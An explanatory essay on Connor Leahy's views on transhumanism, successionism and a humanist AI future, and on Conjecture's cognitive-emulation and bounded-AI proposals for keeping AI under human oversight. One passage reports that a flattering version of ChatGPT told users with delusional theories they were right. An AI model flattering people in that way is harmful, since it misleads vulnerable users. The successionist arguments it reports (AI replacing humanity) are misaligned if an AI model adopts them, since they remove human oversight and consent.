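# Connor Leahy's transhumanism and hopes for a good future with AI

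## Who Connor Leahy is and in what sense a transhumanist

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who now campaigns full time for a legal ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all of humanity combined. Leahy also speaks warmly of technology in general, and wants AI that speeds up science and produces wealth. This combination is common among people who worry that AI could cause human extinction, because much of that worry began among transhumanists who had expected machines to abolish death. It is hard to establish whether Leahy is also a transhumanist, despite Leahy's association with this group.

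In 2019, as a student, Leahy put together a system in a dormitory room for training a model like GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first withheld from the public. In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that set out to replicate GPT-2's much larger successor, GPT-3, and to give the results away. It published a large collection of training text, the Pile, and then a series of open models. One of them, GPT-J, was the largest open model of its kind when it appeared in June 2021. Leahy later turned away from this work. In a German-language video interview, Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* (2025), they explained that their open-source colleagues had no deep interest in whether the systems were safe. (The listing dates the video to October 2025, but Leahy speaks in it as a ControlAI employee and discusses events of June 2026, so the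 recording must come from about then.)

Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in 2022 as a for-profit company in London working on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people actually want. The EA Forum lists Andrej Karpathy, Patrick and John Collison and Sam Bankman-Fried among Conjecture's backers. Leahy was its chief executive until 2026. The company first studied what goes on inside neural networks, then moved to cognitive emulation, a plan for AI that reasons in steps people can follow. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and later told Everlast AI that the money for safety research had not been available. Leahy then became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit they already advised, and now spends their days explaining superintelligence to members of Congress and their staff.

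Leahy discusses the future in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), and defined both in June 2025 for Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification. Leahy said that nobody agrees on these words and that the definitions were their own. They defined AI as software that does things nobody knows how to write down as code. AGI can do anything a human can do, at least as well as a human does it. When Hagens asked about playing football and digging trenches, Leahy narrowed this to intellectual tasks that a person could do on a computer, with a robot body optional. Leahy also offered a "cuter" version, in which AGI has whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack that took one of these two closely related species to the moon. ASI is a system "more competent at all relevant tasks than all of humanity put together". Such a system would outdo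 all states combined and the whole economy, which can make advanced computer chips although no single person can. In the summer of 2026, Leahy described superintelligence more loosely, as systems vastly more competent than humans at almost all relevant tasks. A machine could meet that definition without matching humanity as a whole.

### Transhumanism, techno-optimism and the Extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and bounded intelligence. Some scholars add to this definition. Jeffrey (2025), in *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, describes it as a philosophical worldview that grew into a cultural movement and whose main concern is to accelerate human evolution past its present limits. The difference matters here because someone can want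 people to be free to live to two hundred without being in a hurry to make that possible. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, says the desire for new capacities is as ancient as the species.

Techno-optimism is the view that technology has mostly improved human life and can continue to do so. A techno-optimist need not want to alter human beings. The word took on a more combative sense in October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" praising technology and free markets. According to *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein* (Hagy, 2023), the manifesto opens with "We are being lied to" and complains that the stories of Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator haunt people's nightmares. Anyone who takes the Terminator story half seriously will feel unwelcome among techno-optimists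 of Andreessen's kind, but can still be a techno-optimist in the plain sense of the word.

The Extropians, a group of libertarian futurists that formed in the 1980s, are part of the history of both ideas. *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention on which Leahy is a guest, recounts the group's story with two early members, Max More and Natasha Vita-More. The group named itself after "extropy", a word it coined for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to fall apart. Its members argued by email through the 1990s and into the 2000s about colonies on Mars, radical life extension, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. Some wore tags showing that they had arranged for a company to freeze their heads or bodies after death. Many called themselves transhumanists. Superintelligence excited them most. They expected it to cure death and solve everything else,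 and some hoped to merge with it and become "something posthuman".

The people on that list included Nick Bostrom, who later brought the idea of superintelligence to a wide public, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. A teenager called Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote so much and so persuasively that he soon dominated the discussion. In the early 2000s he ran the Singularity Institute and toured technology companies, telling them that no human endeavour mattered more than building AI. He then concluded that nobody would be able to control the result, and he has argued against building it ever since. The people who want to race to superintelligence and the people who want to stop it therefore have a common origin in the list's discussions.

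Leahy was 31 in the summer of 2026, so they were an infant when the Extropians were most active. Their connection to the group is a blog post by Yudkowsky that they came across as a teenager. They took from it a fear of uncontrollable AI, but that does not show that they adopted the rest of the Extropian programme.

### Leahy's own words, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 Leahy, then still running Conjecture, talked at length with Spencer Greenberg for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future* (2023). Leahy did not adopt a label, but came closest to stating a creed when Greenberg asked about people who tell AI developers simply to stop. Leahy agreed with those people, then looked around the air-conditioned flat they were sitting in and said that Leahy's own ancestors "worked very hard to enable me to have all these beautiful things", and that the present generation owes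 the next one the same effort. Most techno-optimists would share this gratitude for material progress. Another line from the interview, "Imagine if you could take a pill that made you ten times smarter", could be misread out of context as recommending such a pill. Leahy was explaining why a machine with a goal would try to become more intelligent.

In December 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out Conjecture's plans and held that the goal of technology is, or ought to be, human flourishing. Leahy and Alfour's choice of "humanist" is revealing, since they could easily have written "transhumanist" for an audience of programmers. However, the essay describes a company's vision of AI, and Leahy did not write it alone.

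In November 2025, an interviewer on *The Last Invention* asked Leahy whether they had started out as a techno-optimist, "what you might call an accelerationist". Leahy replied, "I was an accelerationist between like the age of like 16 and 19," and compared that period to their emo phase. Accelerationism here means little more than wanting AGI soon. The young Leahy had asked how to help the most people, and had reasoned that whoever built intelligence could use it to do all of science and cure all diseases. Leahy then read Yudkowsky's post, which pointed out that something very smart would probably be hard to control, and reacted with "oh yeah, duh". Leahy assumed that the problem was decades off, around 2040 or 2050, and carried on with other things until GPT-2 convinced them otherwise.

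Leahy described the same ambition and the same fear to Everlast AI the following summer, but said the change of mind came at 19 or 20 from their own reasoning, and didn't mention the blog post. They reasoned that a machine able to cure cancer, which had defeated generations of scientists, would have to be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they asked who should own it.

*The Last Invention* also includes the answer "Yeah, I was and I am" to a question about techno-optimism. The speaker is almost certainly the other guest, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, rather than Leahy. The published transcript does not name its speakers, but this one goes on to describe an early interest in charter cities, new towns that would try out new forms of government.

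When Leahy uses the word "transhumanist", it refers to other people. An interviewer for Everlast AI brought up a 1967 poem in which humans live at leisure among the animals, watched over by "machines of loving grace", a phrase that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, borrowed as the title of an essay. The interviewer asked whether the AI companies really want humanity to end up in such a zoo. Leahy answered that people who talk this way are either nihilists, who only want money, or transhumanists, who want humans replaced, improved or made immortal and believe in this as others believe in a religion. Leahy knows many of these transhumanists from the big AI laboratories. The published English is translated from German, so the exact words deserve little weight, but the answer plainly distances Leahy from transhumanists. Leahy did not say that they had once been a transhumanist, or that they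 still were a more careful kind of one.

Leahy gave the last of these self-descriptions around 1 July 2026, on Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*. Introducing their job at ControlAI, Leahy said, "In the past, I was a tech guy", and added that they now work in politics. That describes a change of profession, and Leahy also said that listeners could surely still hear the nerd.

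Leahy never calls themselves a transhumanist in these four long interviews. They have spoken and written a great deal elsewhere, and one clear sentence in another recording would settle whether they identify as one. Without that, others might still apply the label to Leahy, and whether it fits depends on which of three claims it stands for.

### Three claims under one label

A person who hears "transhumanist" in a conversation about AI may take it to mean that human enhancement is desirable, that technology has been good so far, or that AI should come quickly. The early Extropians tended to believe all three. Leahy agrees, with a large exception, that technology has been good so far, but rejects the view that AI should come quickly. Leahy's position on human enhancement, the defining concern of transhumanism, is oddly hard to determine.

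Much of the difficulty comes from Leahy's habit of treating the wish to improve humans and the wish to replace them as the same. The idea that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity has its own name, successionism. It is close to the opposite of what someone taking an anti-ageing drug wants, which is to stay alive. Leahy partly concedes this, telling Everlast AI that whether "we" or "they" become immortal depends on how one looks at it. Leahy's usage also has some precedent, since the Extropians hoped to merge with machines. On *Modern CTO*, however, Leahy dismissed talk of humans merging with AI as "comic book Marvel nonsense".

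Their argument, though, was mostly about how little anyone knows. Leahy said they would be happy for any children they had to inherit their legacy, but asked whether anyone could say the same of non-human successors, and under what circumstances. They thought this was perhaps one of the hardest questions in philosophy and that nobody had an answer. This suggests they don't find the whole idea vile. Leahy objects to acting on it now, when developers cannot even make ChatGPT reliably do what they intend.

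None of this concerns enhancement in the ordinary sense, meaning longer lives, better memories and sharper minds for people who remain human. Leahy neither endorses nor rejects that in the interviews. The closest he comes is his teenage plan to cure all diseases, and he has since disowned the method but not the aim. That aim doesn't show that he is a transhumanist, because nearly everyone would like to see diseases cured.

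Leahy's support is easiest to document for the claim that technology has been good so far. "Historically, technology led to amazing things", Leahy and Alfour wrote, and they praised aircraft and nuclear reactors as useful and astoundingly safe. They consider the trouble recent. In their account, engineers used to start small, learn how a thing worked and only then build it large, because those who skipped the middle step tended to blow themselves up. Machine learning removed that check, since a developer can make a neural network more powerful without understanding it any better. They describe social media feeds as the first mass product of this method, and they date the sickness of the internet to roughly the past fifteen years.

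By 2026 the list of exceptions had grown. On *Modern CTO* Leahy added dating apps, wondered whether modern life resembles a zoo in which the animals have stopped breeding, and said of algorithms like TikTok's: "I don't think this is a butterfly. I think this is a parasite." Leahy told Everlast AI that they had no wish to return to an age when children starved at five, but also that more technology would not bring back the friendship, love and art that people have lost. Leahy objects to a way of building technology rather than to technology itself, and the essay offers other industries as proof that a better way exists. But a critic could say, with some justification, that the exceptions cover most of the consumer technology of Leahy's adult life and leave only an optimism about aircraft and reactors. A techno-optimist in Andreessen's style, who sees the fear of new machines as superstition,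 would not consider Leahy a fellow optimist.

Leahy gave up on building AI quickly at the age of 19 or 20. When Greenberg asked in 2023 about the demand that companies stop building AGI, Leahy replied, "Yes, obviously, for God's sake, just stop." They do not want to stop all AI, however. On *Modern CTO*, Leahy complained that companies answer any worry about superintelligence by asking whether the critic is against AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is rather like asking an opponent of nuclear weapons what they have against electricity. Leahy also told Everlast AI that public access to systems like ChatGPT is probably very important, though they would not commit to that view entirely. In the same interview, they said they had lost an entire weekend to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because it was so much fun, and gave this as an example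 of addiction.

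## The future Leahy hopes for

Leahy's December 2024 essay with Gabriel Alfour comes closest to a written account of a good future with AI, although most of it is about software. Leahy and Alfour start with a disappointment, writing that economists a hundred years ago were expecting "a humanist post-scarcity by this point". They name no economist and do not define the phrase. In the best-known forecast of this kind, John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a century people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week.

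Leahy and Alfour's idea of flourishing is a little more definite. They think people should be getting "nice things" from technology as they climb Maslow's hierarchy, a psychologist's ranking of human needs from food and safety up through belonging to self-fulfilment. They can therefore count a hugely popular product as a failure if, for example, it entertains people for free but wears away their friendships, which rank higher on the scale than entertainment. They describe the "crises of fertility, housing, meaning" as recent.

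Leahy and Alfour end the essay with a promise of "incredible economic, scientific and even just entertainment abundance". They think one of the greatest obstacles to this abundance is how badly people design and maintain software. They reason that the economy already runs on human thinking, so software that did such work reliably would be worth a great deal. They also like that in software, unlike most other fields, "a kid with a laptop" can make something that improves millions of lives. But the housing crisis they mention has much more to do with land and planning rules than with bad code. They also close by inviting readers to try Conjecture's programming platform, so the company has a commercial interest in the claim that software is the bottleneck. The promise also depends on humanity first making what they call the sensible choice not to go straight for superintelligence.

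### Algorithmic cancer

Leahy and Alfour believe that the AI most people have encountered so far has worked against flourishing. They call the damage algorithmic cancer and contrast it with what happens to ordinary software. As programmers add to a large program, it becomes harder to understand, until every repair breaks something else and the program stops growing. Leahy and Alfour call this software senescence and consider it a mercy because it limits how far a bad program can spread. Machine learning has no such limit because developers can build systems without understanding them, so a crude system for capturing attention can reach billions of people. Its owners will accept lower quality if that brings more growth, and careful work loses its audience.

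The essay illustrates this with a Google image search for "baby peacock". Leahy and Alfour drew a red frame around each AI-made picture. The fakes were easy to spot because they showed chicks with the showy tail that only adult males grow. Because these pictures match the cute image people already had in mind, they crowd out photographs of real chicks and the work of illustrators who learned what a chick looks like.

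One search cannot show how widespread the problem is. A search company could also fix this case by ranking real photographs higher, so the growth is easier to stop than the word "cancer" implies. Still, someone who didn't know what a young peacock looks like could come away from that search with a false belief, which is worse than seeing ugly pictures.

Recommender algorithms, the programs that select what a person sees next on Facebook or YouTube, are the older case. Leahy and Alfour's main concern about them is responsibility. If a Facebook engineer wrote a line of code that cut the popularity of an ethnic minority's posts by 10%, a court could find the line, the engineer who wrote it and the managers who approved it. When a neural network has the same effect, the company can blame "The Algorithm", and no one is held responsible.

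Leahy took this further in the June 2025 interview with Nate Hagens on The Great Simplification, describing algorithmic cancer as a kind of pollution, in which a company keeps the profit and society bears the harm. Leahy doubted that social networks would make money if they had to pay for that harm. Leahy also reported receiving about ten times as many emails as usual from people with delusional theories on the day OpenAI released an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT. The emails included screenshots of ChatGPT telling the senders they were right. This is evidence from only one inbox, but the timing makes it stronger than the peacock example.

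Leahy's view of who is to blame is less settled. The essay calls the pollution deliberate and cites the lobbyists companies hire to keep regulators away. Leahy told Hagens that some people's daily job is to take away other people's agency, but also that "There are no adults in the room" and that even the social media companies are not really winning. These claims are compatible if employees set out to hold people's attention but nobody chose the effect on society as a whole.

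Leahy told Hagens that a good society would still have some social media and some gambling, and that poker with friends is good fun. It seems obvious to Leahy that someone could build social media that helps people form communities, but Leahy doesn't think it would be profitable and did not say who would pay for it instead.

### Who gets to decide

A year later, around 1 July 2026, Leahy, whose friends have no children, spent the first part of the Modern CTO interview discussing birth rates. The host, Joel Beasley, had seen a clip of him at a conference in Amsterdam, where he was the youngest speaker by about twenty years. In the clip, Leahy asked the other speakers whether they knew how badly one has to abuse a mammal before it stops having children.

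In the interview, Leahy said that they had looked into the research on falling birth rates and found the cause "shockingly unclear", though the line suggests that they know what the abuse is. Leahy said that the decline, which people blame on women's education, correlates just as strongly with men's education. By Leahy's account, Kazakhstan, which honours parents of large families, has reversed its decline, while Hungary, which gives them large tax breaks, has not. Leahy only asks that people of all political views agree that something is wrong before they argue about the cause.

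Even this modest request assumes too much, because a low birth rate is poor evidence of mistreatment. Leahy compares people to zoo animals that won't breed in a bad enclosure, but also mentions pandas, which barely reproduce even with excellent, well-funded care in China. A low birth rate may also reflect what people want. Leahy says that we are able to have children and are "deciding not to", and anyone who values human choice has to allow that some of these decisions are good. Surveys in rich countries often find that people want more children than they end up having, which would support Leahy's case, but Leahy did not mention this.

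Leahy's remarks on dating are better supported, because Leahy can point to a particular change. They said many young people now think it's creepy to approach a stranger in a bar, since dating apps have become the accepted way to show romantic interest. Leahy isn't against culture changing, but asked, "did we endorse that?" (Leahy was wrong to say that Grindr is the only profitable dating app. Match Group, which owns Tinder, has made hundreds of millions of dollars in profit in a year.) Leahy then asked the same question about social media, where Mark Zuckerberg can decide which political speech reaches people, and about AI companies that may end up replacing humans altogether. Leahy said the decision currently belongs to "whoever does it first".

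Leahy's remarks suggest two answers to the objection that people chose all this, since nobody forced them to install Tinder. The first is addiction, which Leahy described to Hagens as a flaw in the human brain that companies pay psychologists to exploit. The second comes from the dating example. Once nearly everyone uses the apps, a person who refuses them can't simply go back to meeting people in bars, because the custom of meeting people there has changed too. No one chose that change when they chose an app, and Leahy wants people to be able to make such choices together.

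This is why consent matters more to Leahy than any particular invention. Leahy told Hagens that they were thinking about "a humanist future" but were "not committing to any specific utopia". They were committed to a process by which humanity would get better at morals, values, institutions and coordination, until people could again expect each year to be better than the last. They said that no person, group or even ethical principle should have total power. They also said that if a poll of the whole world found 90% in favour of building AI without regard for safety, they would disagree, but would find going ahead much more morally acceptable than what is happening now.

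Leahy has said little about what the process should produce. When Hagens asked what they cared about most, Leahy answered, "I just want everyone to be okay", and talked about time with family and friends. Leahy strongly disagrees with people who refuse to have children because of AI. They said that if people stop loving their children, having fun and eating good food, those people have already lost what they were fighting for.

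People could have most of these good things without new technology. Leahy does not express a hope for longer lives, settlements in space or a shorter working week in either interview. Leahy talks about work as something people stand to lose, because those who lose their jobs lose economic power and then political power. *The Compendium* (2024), by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, sets out to explain the race to AGI and "what we need to do to avoid catastrophe" rather than to describe life afterwards. Leahy told Hagens about a new project, Torchbearer, that would work on building a humanist future. Asked what they would do with a magic wand, Leahy wished for a textbook from the future with the answers to AI alignment, coordination and all of moral philosophy, in language simple enough for a five-year-old.

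Hoping for a process can be reasonable when nobody knows the answers. But Leahy does not say which institutions would run it, or what would happen to a minority that wanted something else.

### Successors and merging with machines

Beasley also asked Leahy about the idea that humans are a "biological bootloader" for something more advanced. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system, so the comparison implies that humanity's role is to get AI running and step aside. Leahy called the idea "extremely sociopathic" and said it amounts to telling people that their children should die because the greater good will come from machines.

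Beasley then suggested a gentler version, in which humanity is a caterpillar that turns into a butterfly. Leahy took this more seriously, and it led them to ask what kind of successors people would endorse, a question they left open. Their scorn for merging with AI is likewise for people who talk about it now. Humans are already "losing the fight against Facebook", Leahy said, and Facebook is far weaker than a superintelligence. Leahy began to describe what might change if generations of philosophers and scientists worked on how to live with AI without being enslaved by it, but did not finish the thought.

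Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* distinguishes people who want to upload themselves to computers from people who want to create and make way for autonomous AIs that have nothing of us in them. It rejects uploading on principle, because a copied person could be in two places at once and a self cannot be duplicated. Leahy's objection to merging is more practical and leaves more room for the idea, because it rests on a lack of knowledge, which can be remedied.

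Dan Faggella, the founder of an AI market research firm, argues for the second proposal. According to the Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, he organised an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told attendees that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, which is nearly what Leahy and Alfour had written. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Vox introduced the article with a call for "a new humanism" to oppose people who want AI to replace humanity.

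Faggella's view is harder to dismiss than the bootloader remark because he requires a successor to be worthy. In *AI After Us* (2026), a podcast conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, he discussed whether it matters if an AI is sentient and which kinds of succession to avoid. The computer scientist Richard Sutton goes further. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he thinks that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it, even though the machines may displace us from existence.

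The argument for a worthy successor is about what makes a life valuable. If it is something like consciousness or understanding, another being might have more of it than we do, and preferring humans begins to look like favouritism. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* makes this point, arguing that anyone who says what determines value has to accept that replacing humans could turn out to be best, so it is illegitimate to rule out every form of succession now. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the idea appeals to people because AI risk is painful to think about, and calling our replacement heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. That may well be why some people believe it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

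Leahy and Faggella could agree on Faggella's theory of value and still disagree about who may act on it, so Leahy does not need to refute the theory. By Leahy's standard, replacing humanity with even a splendid successor would be an imposition if most people had refused. Leahy would presumably object less if nearly everyone had agreed, so the two positions are closer than Leahy's tone suggests. Even then, the people who voted against replacement would be replaced too, and Leahy's remark about the 90% does not address them.

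They differ more on daily life. Faggella expects most people to have an AI agent they can talk to all the time, and in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* he calls this "a wildly divergent change in the human experience". Leahy told Hagens, with evident disgust, about Zuckerberg's suggestion that AI could supply the friends people lack.

Whether Leahy's position is still transhumanist depends on the definition. Globaia's critical account defines transhumanism partly as the view that humanity should transcend itself, which Leahy has never said. If letting people enhance themselves is enough, Leahy comes close to permitting it when telling Hagens what they care about most: "if you wanna do some crazy stuff that's fun, that's also fine". But transhumanists usually treat enhancement as a matter for the individual, while Leahy's question about dating apps is whether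 we as a society endorsed the change. A drug that let people live to two hundred would change marriage, careers and politics at least as much as Tinder changed courtship, so Leahy would have the same reason to ask that question about it.

The EA Forum post *Transhumanism and AI* argues that caution of this sort is compatible with transhumanism, since nobody calls a civil engineer "anti-bridge" for making sure bridges stay up. The comparison fits Leahy's views on AI quite well, but it fits their views on enhancement less well, because the engineer wants the bridge and Leahy has not said whether they want enhancement.

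## The bounded AI that is meant to bring it about

Leahy's hope for abundance depends on AI that can do useful mental work but is bounded, meaning its makers understand it well enough to say in advance what it cannot do. In early 2023, Conjecture proposed building such AI through cognitive emulation, or CoEm, its plan for AI that reasons in human-like steps. By the end of 2024, Leahy and Alfour had made cognitive emulation the last stage of a longer plan, which mostly concerned ordinary problems of writing good software.

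### Good at chess for human reasons

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) promised "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". People could leave a fully aligned AGI to work unsupervised because it would have the right values. A boundable system would still need a careful user, but the user would know the system's limits. Conjecture thought boundable systems were a far simpler goal. It gave few technical details because it didn't want to help companies racing to build the most powerful AI they could.

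The proposal calls for AI that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A human player looks a few moves ahead, recognises familiar threats and can often explain a move afterwards. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human, but nobody wrote down the ideas it uses. If people know why a player is good, they also have some idea of where that player will go wrong.

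Conjecture wanted to emulate the logic of human thought rather than copy the brain. Some futurists would scan a person's brain and run the copy on a computer, trusting it because they trust the person and the scan. The copy would be as hard to read as the original, whereas Conjecture wanted a system that people could understand directly. Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, if it did what a human mind would logically do and had no hidden side effects. Conjecture compared this approach to Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors by default and makes programmers write "unsafe" wherever they switch the protection off.

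Conjecture wanted to keep track of what it called Magic in the same way. Magic is computation that works although nobody understands how, which includes most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would contain some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and to record where it was.

Developers usually make AI more capable by adding Magic. They train a larger network and then find out what it can do, and people were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. Statistical laws describe how models improve with size, but they can't be used to predict which abilities will appear. Conjecture hoped that builders who understood each part could predict the abilities of the whole and keep them within the human range. It chose that range because human limits are familiar and laws and institutions are already built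 around them, not because it considered humans especially safe. Its test was that anyone running a system that involves humans should be able to replace them with cognitive emulations without much changing.

The system also had to be easy to redirect. Conjecture pointed out that people can devote themselves to almost any task, such as finishing a video game slightly faster, and that employers can pay workers to do many kinds of job. It expected a system that thinks like a human to have the same flexibility, and thought its builders could mostly leave out emotions, values and desires. Conjecture gave no evidence for this. Workers usually take on new tasks because they want something, such as wages, so a system without desires might not be as flexible.

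In 2023, Conjecture wanted to use bounded systems to speed up alignment research, including work on aligning superintelligence, and so end the most dangerous period before anyone deployed an AGI. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, published that July, describes the nearer-term product as a library of "human-level AI macros", small routines for particular tasks, with a person in the loop and language models used sparingly. If it worked, the main danger would shift from AI with the wrong aims to people who misused it.

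Conjecture admitted in February that cognitive emulation did nothing to stop a malicious or negligent user, and that it was a slower way to reach AGI. It again used the example of chess, where IBM's Deep Blue took a lot of bespoke human work and was far weaker than the simpler AlphaZero. This is a serious concession, since it suggests that builders who insist on humanlike reasoning may end up with weaker systems as well as slower progress.

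### What readers objected to

One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Cognitive Emulation*, a decent amateur chess player, responded to its chess example. They said they looked no further ahead than they had as a beginner. Puzzles and practice games had instead given them an "entirely opaque intuition" for good moves, which they could rarely put into words. AlphaZero frightened them because it seemed to play the same way. If they are right, a machine that plays chess for human reasons will rely heavily on Magic. One player's introspection is weak evidence, and chess teachers can explain some of what they know. But Conjecture itself had counted intuition as Magic, so it should have shown how much of human skill people can explain.

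Another commenter raised what seems to me a harder problem for the idea of a human range, that of speed and numbers. Anyone who wants one human-level mind working at human speed can hire a person. A thousand such minds running a thousand times faster would be a completely different system, and the commenter saw no plan for making that system safe as a whole. Laws restrain people partly because people are slow and cannot copy themselves. Builders could also cap the speed and number of copies, but they would lose much of the economic benefit. A different reader worried that human minds are hard to understand and correct. A more sympathetic commenter answered that researchers could edit an emulation, wipe its memory and run it through thousands of test scenarios. That would help them find faults in a single emulation, but it is less clear that it would help them predict what a thousand would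 do together.

Prediction is also harder than the proposal implies. In *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023) imagined scientists who completely understood a two-year-old's brain. These scientists could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same brain will be able to do at thirty. A system that learns poses the same difficulty. Orpheus16 and NicholasKees also doubted that people are easy to redirect, and asked how anyone would change the goals of an equally clever and powerful neighbour.

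Leahy called these great questions and said Conjecture planned to answer them in a post within a couple of weeks. Another reader, Mikhail Samin, later asked whether the answers were still coming, and nobody replied.

In a Future of Life Institute interview quoted in *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, Leahy described wanting a system that could do science or run a company without killing its user, as long as the user was responsible and followed the exact protocol. Leahy expected that someone could make it superhuman just by "changing variables", and said that "then you die". The limit would therefore be partly a setting that a reckless owner could change. Leahy proposed keeping the system secure, in close cooperation with governments, and offering people whatever they wanted in return for not building AGI. The response called this plan another case of "the good guys with the good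 AI", and warned that rivals would copy the design without the caution.

### Instructions for an intern

The December 2024 roadmap is much more concrete. Leahy and Alfour say that people want cognitive software from AI, meaning programs that carry out instructions a person could follow but ordinary code cannot express. These are instructions you could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. "Read these complaints and pass on the urgent ones" would qualify, because most interns could do it but no programmer can define "urgent" exactly.

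Language models can already follow such instructions, but Leahy and Alfour think developers have no proper method for making them reliable. They retell a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database, whose code nobody fully understood. After changing one line, an engineer had to run millions of tests, which took days, and then fix thousands of failures. Leahy and Alfour consider AI development worse because developers cannot test one small part of a neural network by itself, as Oracle's engineers could with their code, and can only check how the whole network behaves.

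Their roadmap has five phases, although Conjecture was working on several of them at once.

| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Make AI programs easy to write and run | Tactics, a platform open to users |
| 2. Language | Give programmers finer control over language models | CTAC, an early proof of concept |
| 3. Breadth | Add many skills without losing track of them | Some debugging tools, in house only |
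| 4. Depth | Teach a model new things and know what it learned | Unpublished research |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Build large systems that reason in human steps | Some work done, few details given |

Tactics came out of frustration with clumsy infrastructure, which had slowed Conjecture's researchers more than any shortage of ideas, according to Leahy and Alfour. The platform handled databases, logins and servers, so a single line asking a language model for "a random fluffy mammal" became a working web service. This made programmers' work easier but did not limit the language model itself.

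CTAC, short for Cognitive Tactics, has more to do with safety. Leahy and Alfour reject the idea that alignment is an esoteric branch of philosophy, because designers of programming languages have long worked on how to tell a computer what you want and get it. Their inspiration was Ltac, a language for directing Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician using Ltac can write "try" before a step, and if the step fails, Coq restores the proof to its earlier state. They wanted equally simple commands for language models. One would check a program's recent steps and, if something seemed wrong, pause the program until a person had looked at it. Another, "reify", would turn a series of steps into a reusable program.

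The analogy is imperfect, however, because Coq detects with certainty when a step in a proof has failed, and no comparable tool detects when a model has misjudged a complaint. A person or another model has to decide that, and the other model is also Magic.

### Voyager's skills

The third phase adds breadth, meaning more tasks of roughly the same difficulty. Leahy and Alfour explain it with Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft, a video game where players dig up materials and turn them into useful objects.

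GPT-4 receives a task and writes a short JavaScript program, called a skill, that sends commands to the game. Voyager saves each skill in a library, and GPT-4 can use old skills when it writes new ones for harder tasks. The neural network never acts in the game directly. Voyager improves because its library grows, while the network stays the same. Leahy and Alfour call this a crystalline learning system, since what it learns is stored in separate pieces of code.

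This design is attractive because people can read code. Someone who wants to know how Voyager mines coal can open the file "mineCoalOre" and change or delete it. Leahy and Alfour then imagine the same design with control of a computer's mouse and keyboard. Left alone, this system would be quite unsafe, because nothing would limit what it might learn. But its developers could measure how complicated each skill is and discard those that nobody can understand, or write the skills themselves. They could also inspect a skill before it runs, pause it while it runs and study the record afterwards.

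Voyager also shows how this goes wrong. Its early skills included sensible ones such as "craftChest", but it later produced "catchFiveFishSafely", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A competent programmer would write one mining skill and let the user choose the ore, the tool and the amount. Voyager wrote the number five into the skill and then, judging by the name, made a second version. A person can still read any one of these files, but a library of thousands would be hard to understand as a whole, and Leahy and Alfour want to avoid that kind of software. They call this the key problem of the phase and propose better debugging tools, stricter checks and old-fashioned measures of complexity, but they do not claim to have solved it.

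Even a tidy library would leave a lot of Magic, because GPT-4 decides which skill to write and when to use it, and those decisions don't appear in the code. This hardly matters in Minecraft, but on a real computer, the system could email the wrong file to the wrong person even if the skills for opening files and sending emails had each passed inspection.

### Empty language models

Some abilities do not fit into readable skills. Leahy and Alfour mention writing in a certain style and tasks that must be done quickly. For these, developers have to change the language model itself, and the fourth phase, depth, is meant to let them do so in a controlled way. A developer would add one piece of knowledge to the model, check how it had combined with the knowledge already there, and undo the change if the result was bad.

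This is difficult with an existing model because nobody knows everything it has learned, and Leahy and Alfour write that reverse engineering "seems hopeless". As a speculative alternative, they propose an empty language model, which would at first learn patterns but no facts. Developers would then add the facts an application needs, one at a time, and watch what the model concluded from each. A model for writing code would not need to learn about human psychology, which an ordinary model can pick up even from programmers' comments.

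Conjecture never trained one. The roadmap says this was too expensive and includes a request for funding. A reader who had heard from Leahy that the obstacles were computing power and staff suggested that a doctoral student with two graphics cards could make a start, but got no reply. Conjecture worked instead on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and tried to predict what a model would infer from new facts. Leahy and Alfour called this research highly speculative, but also wrote that they had made significant progress and thought they knew "how to get all the way". They published no results with the roadmap that would let a reader judge these claims.

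I doubt that patterns and facts can be separated so neatly. "Paris is the capital of France" is a fact, and the order of words in a sentence is a pattern, but "people lie when they are afraid" is hard to classify. The most worrying abilities, such as planning and persuasion, may also consist largely of patterns, which an empty model would have learned before anyone started carefully adding facts.

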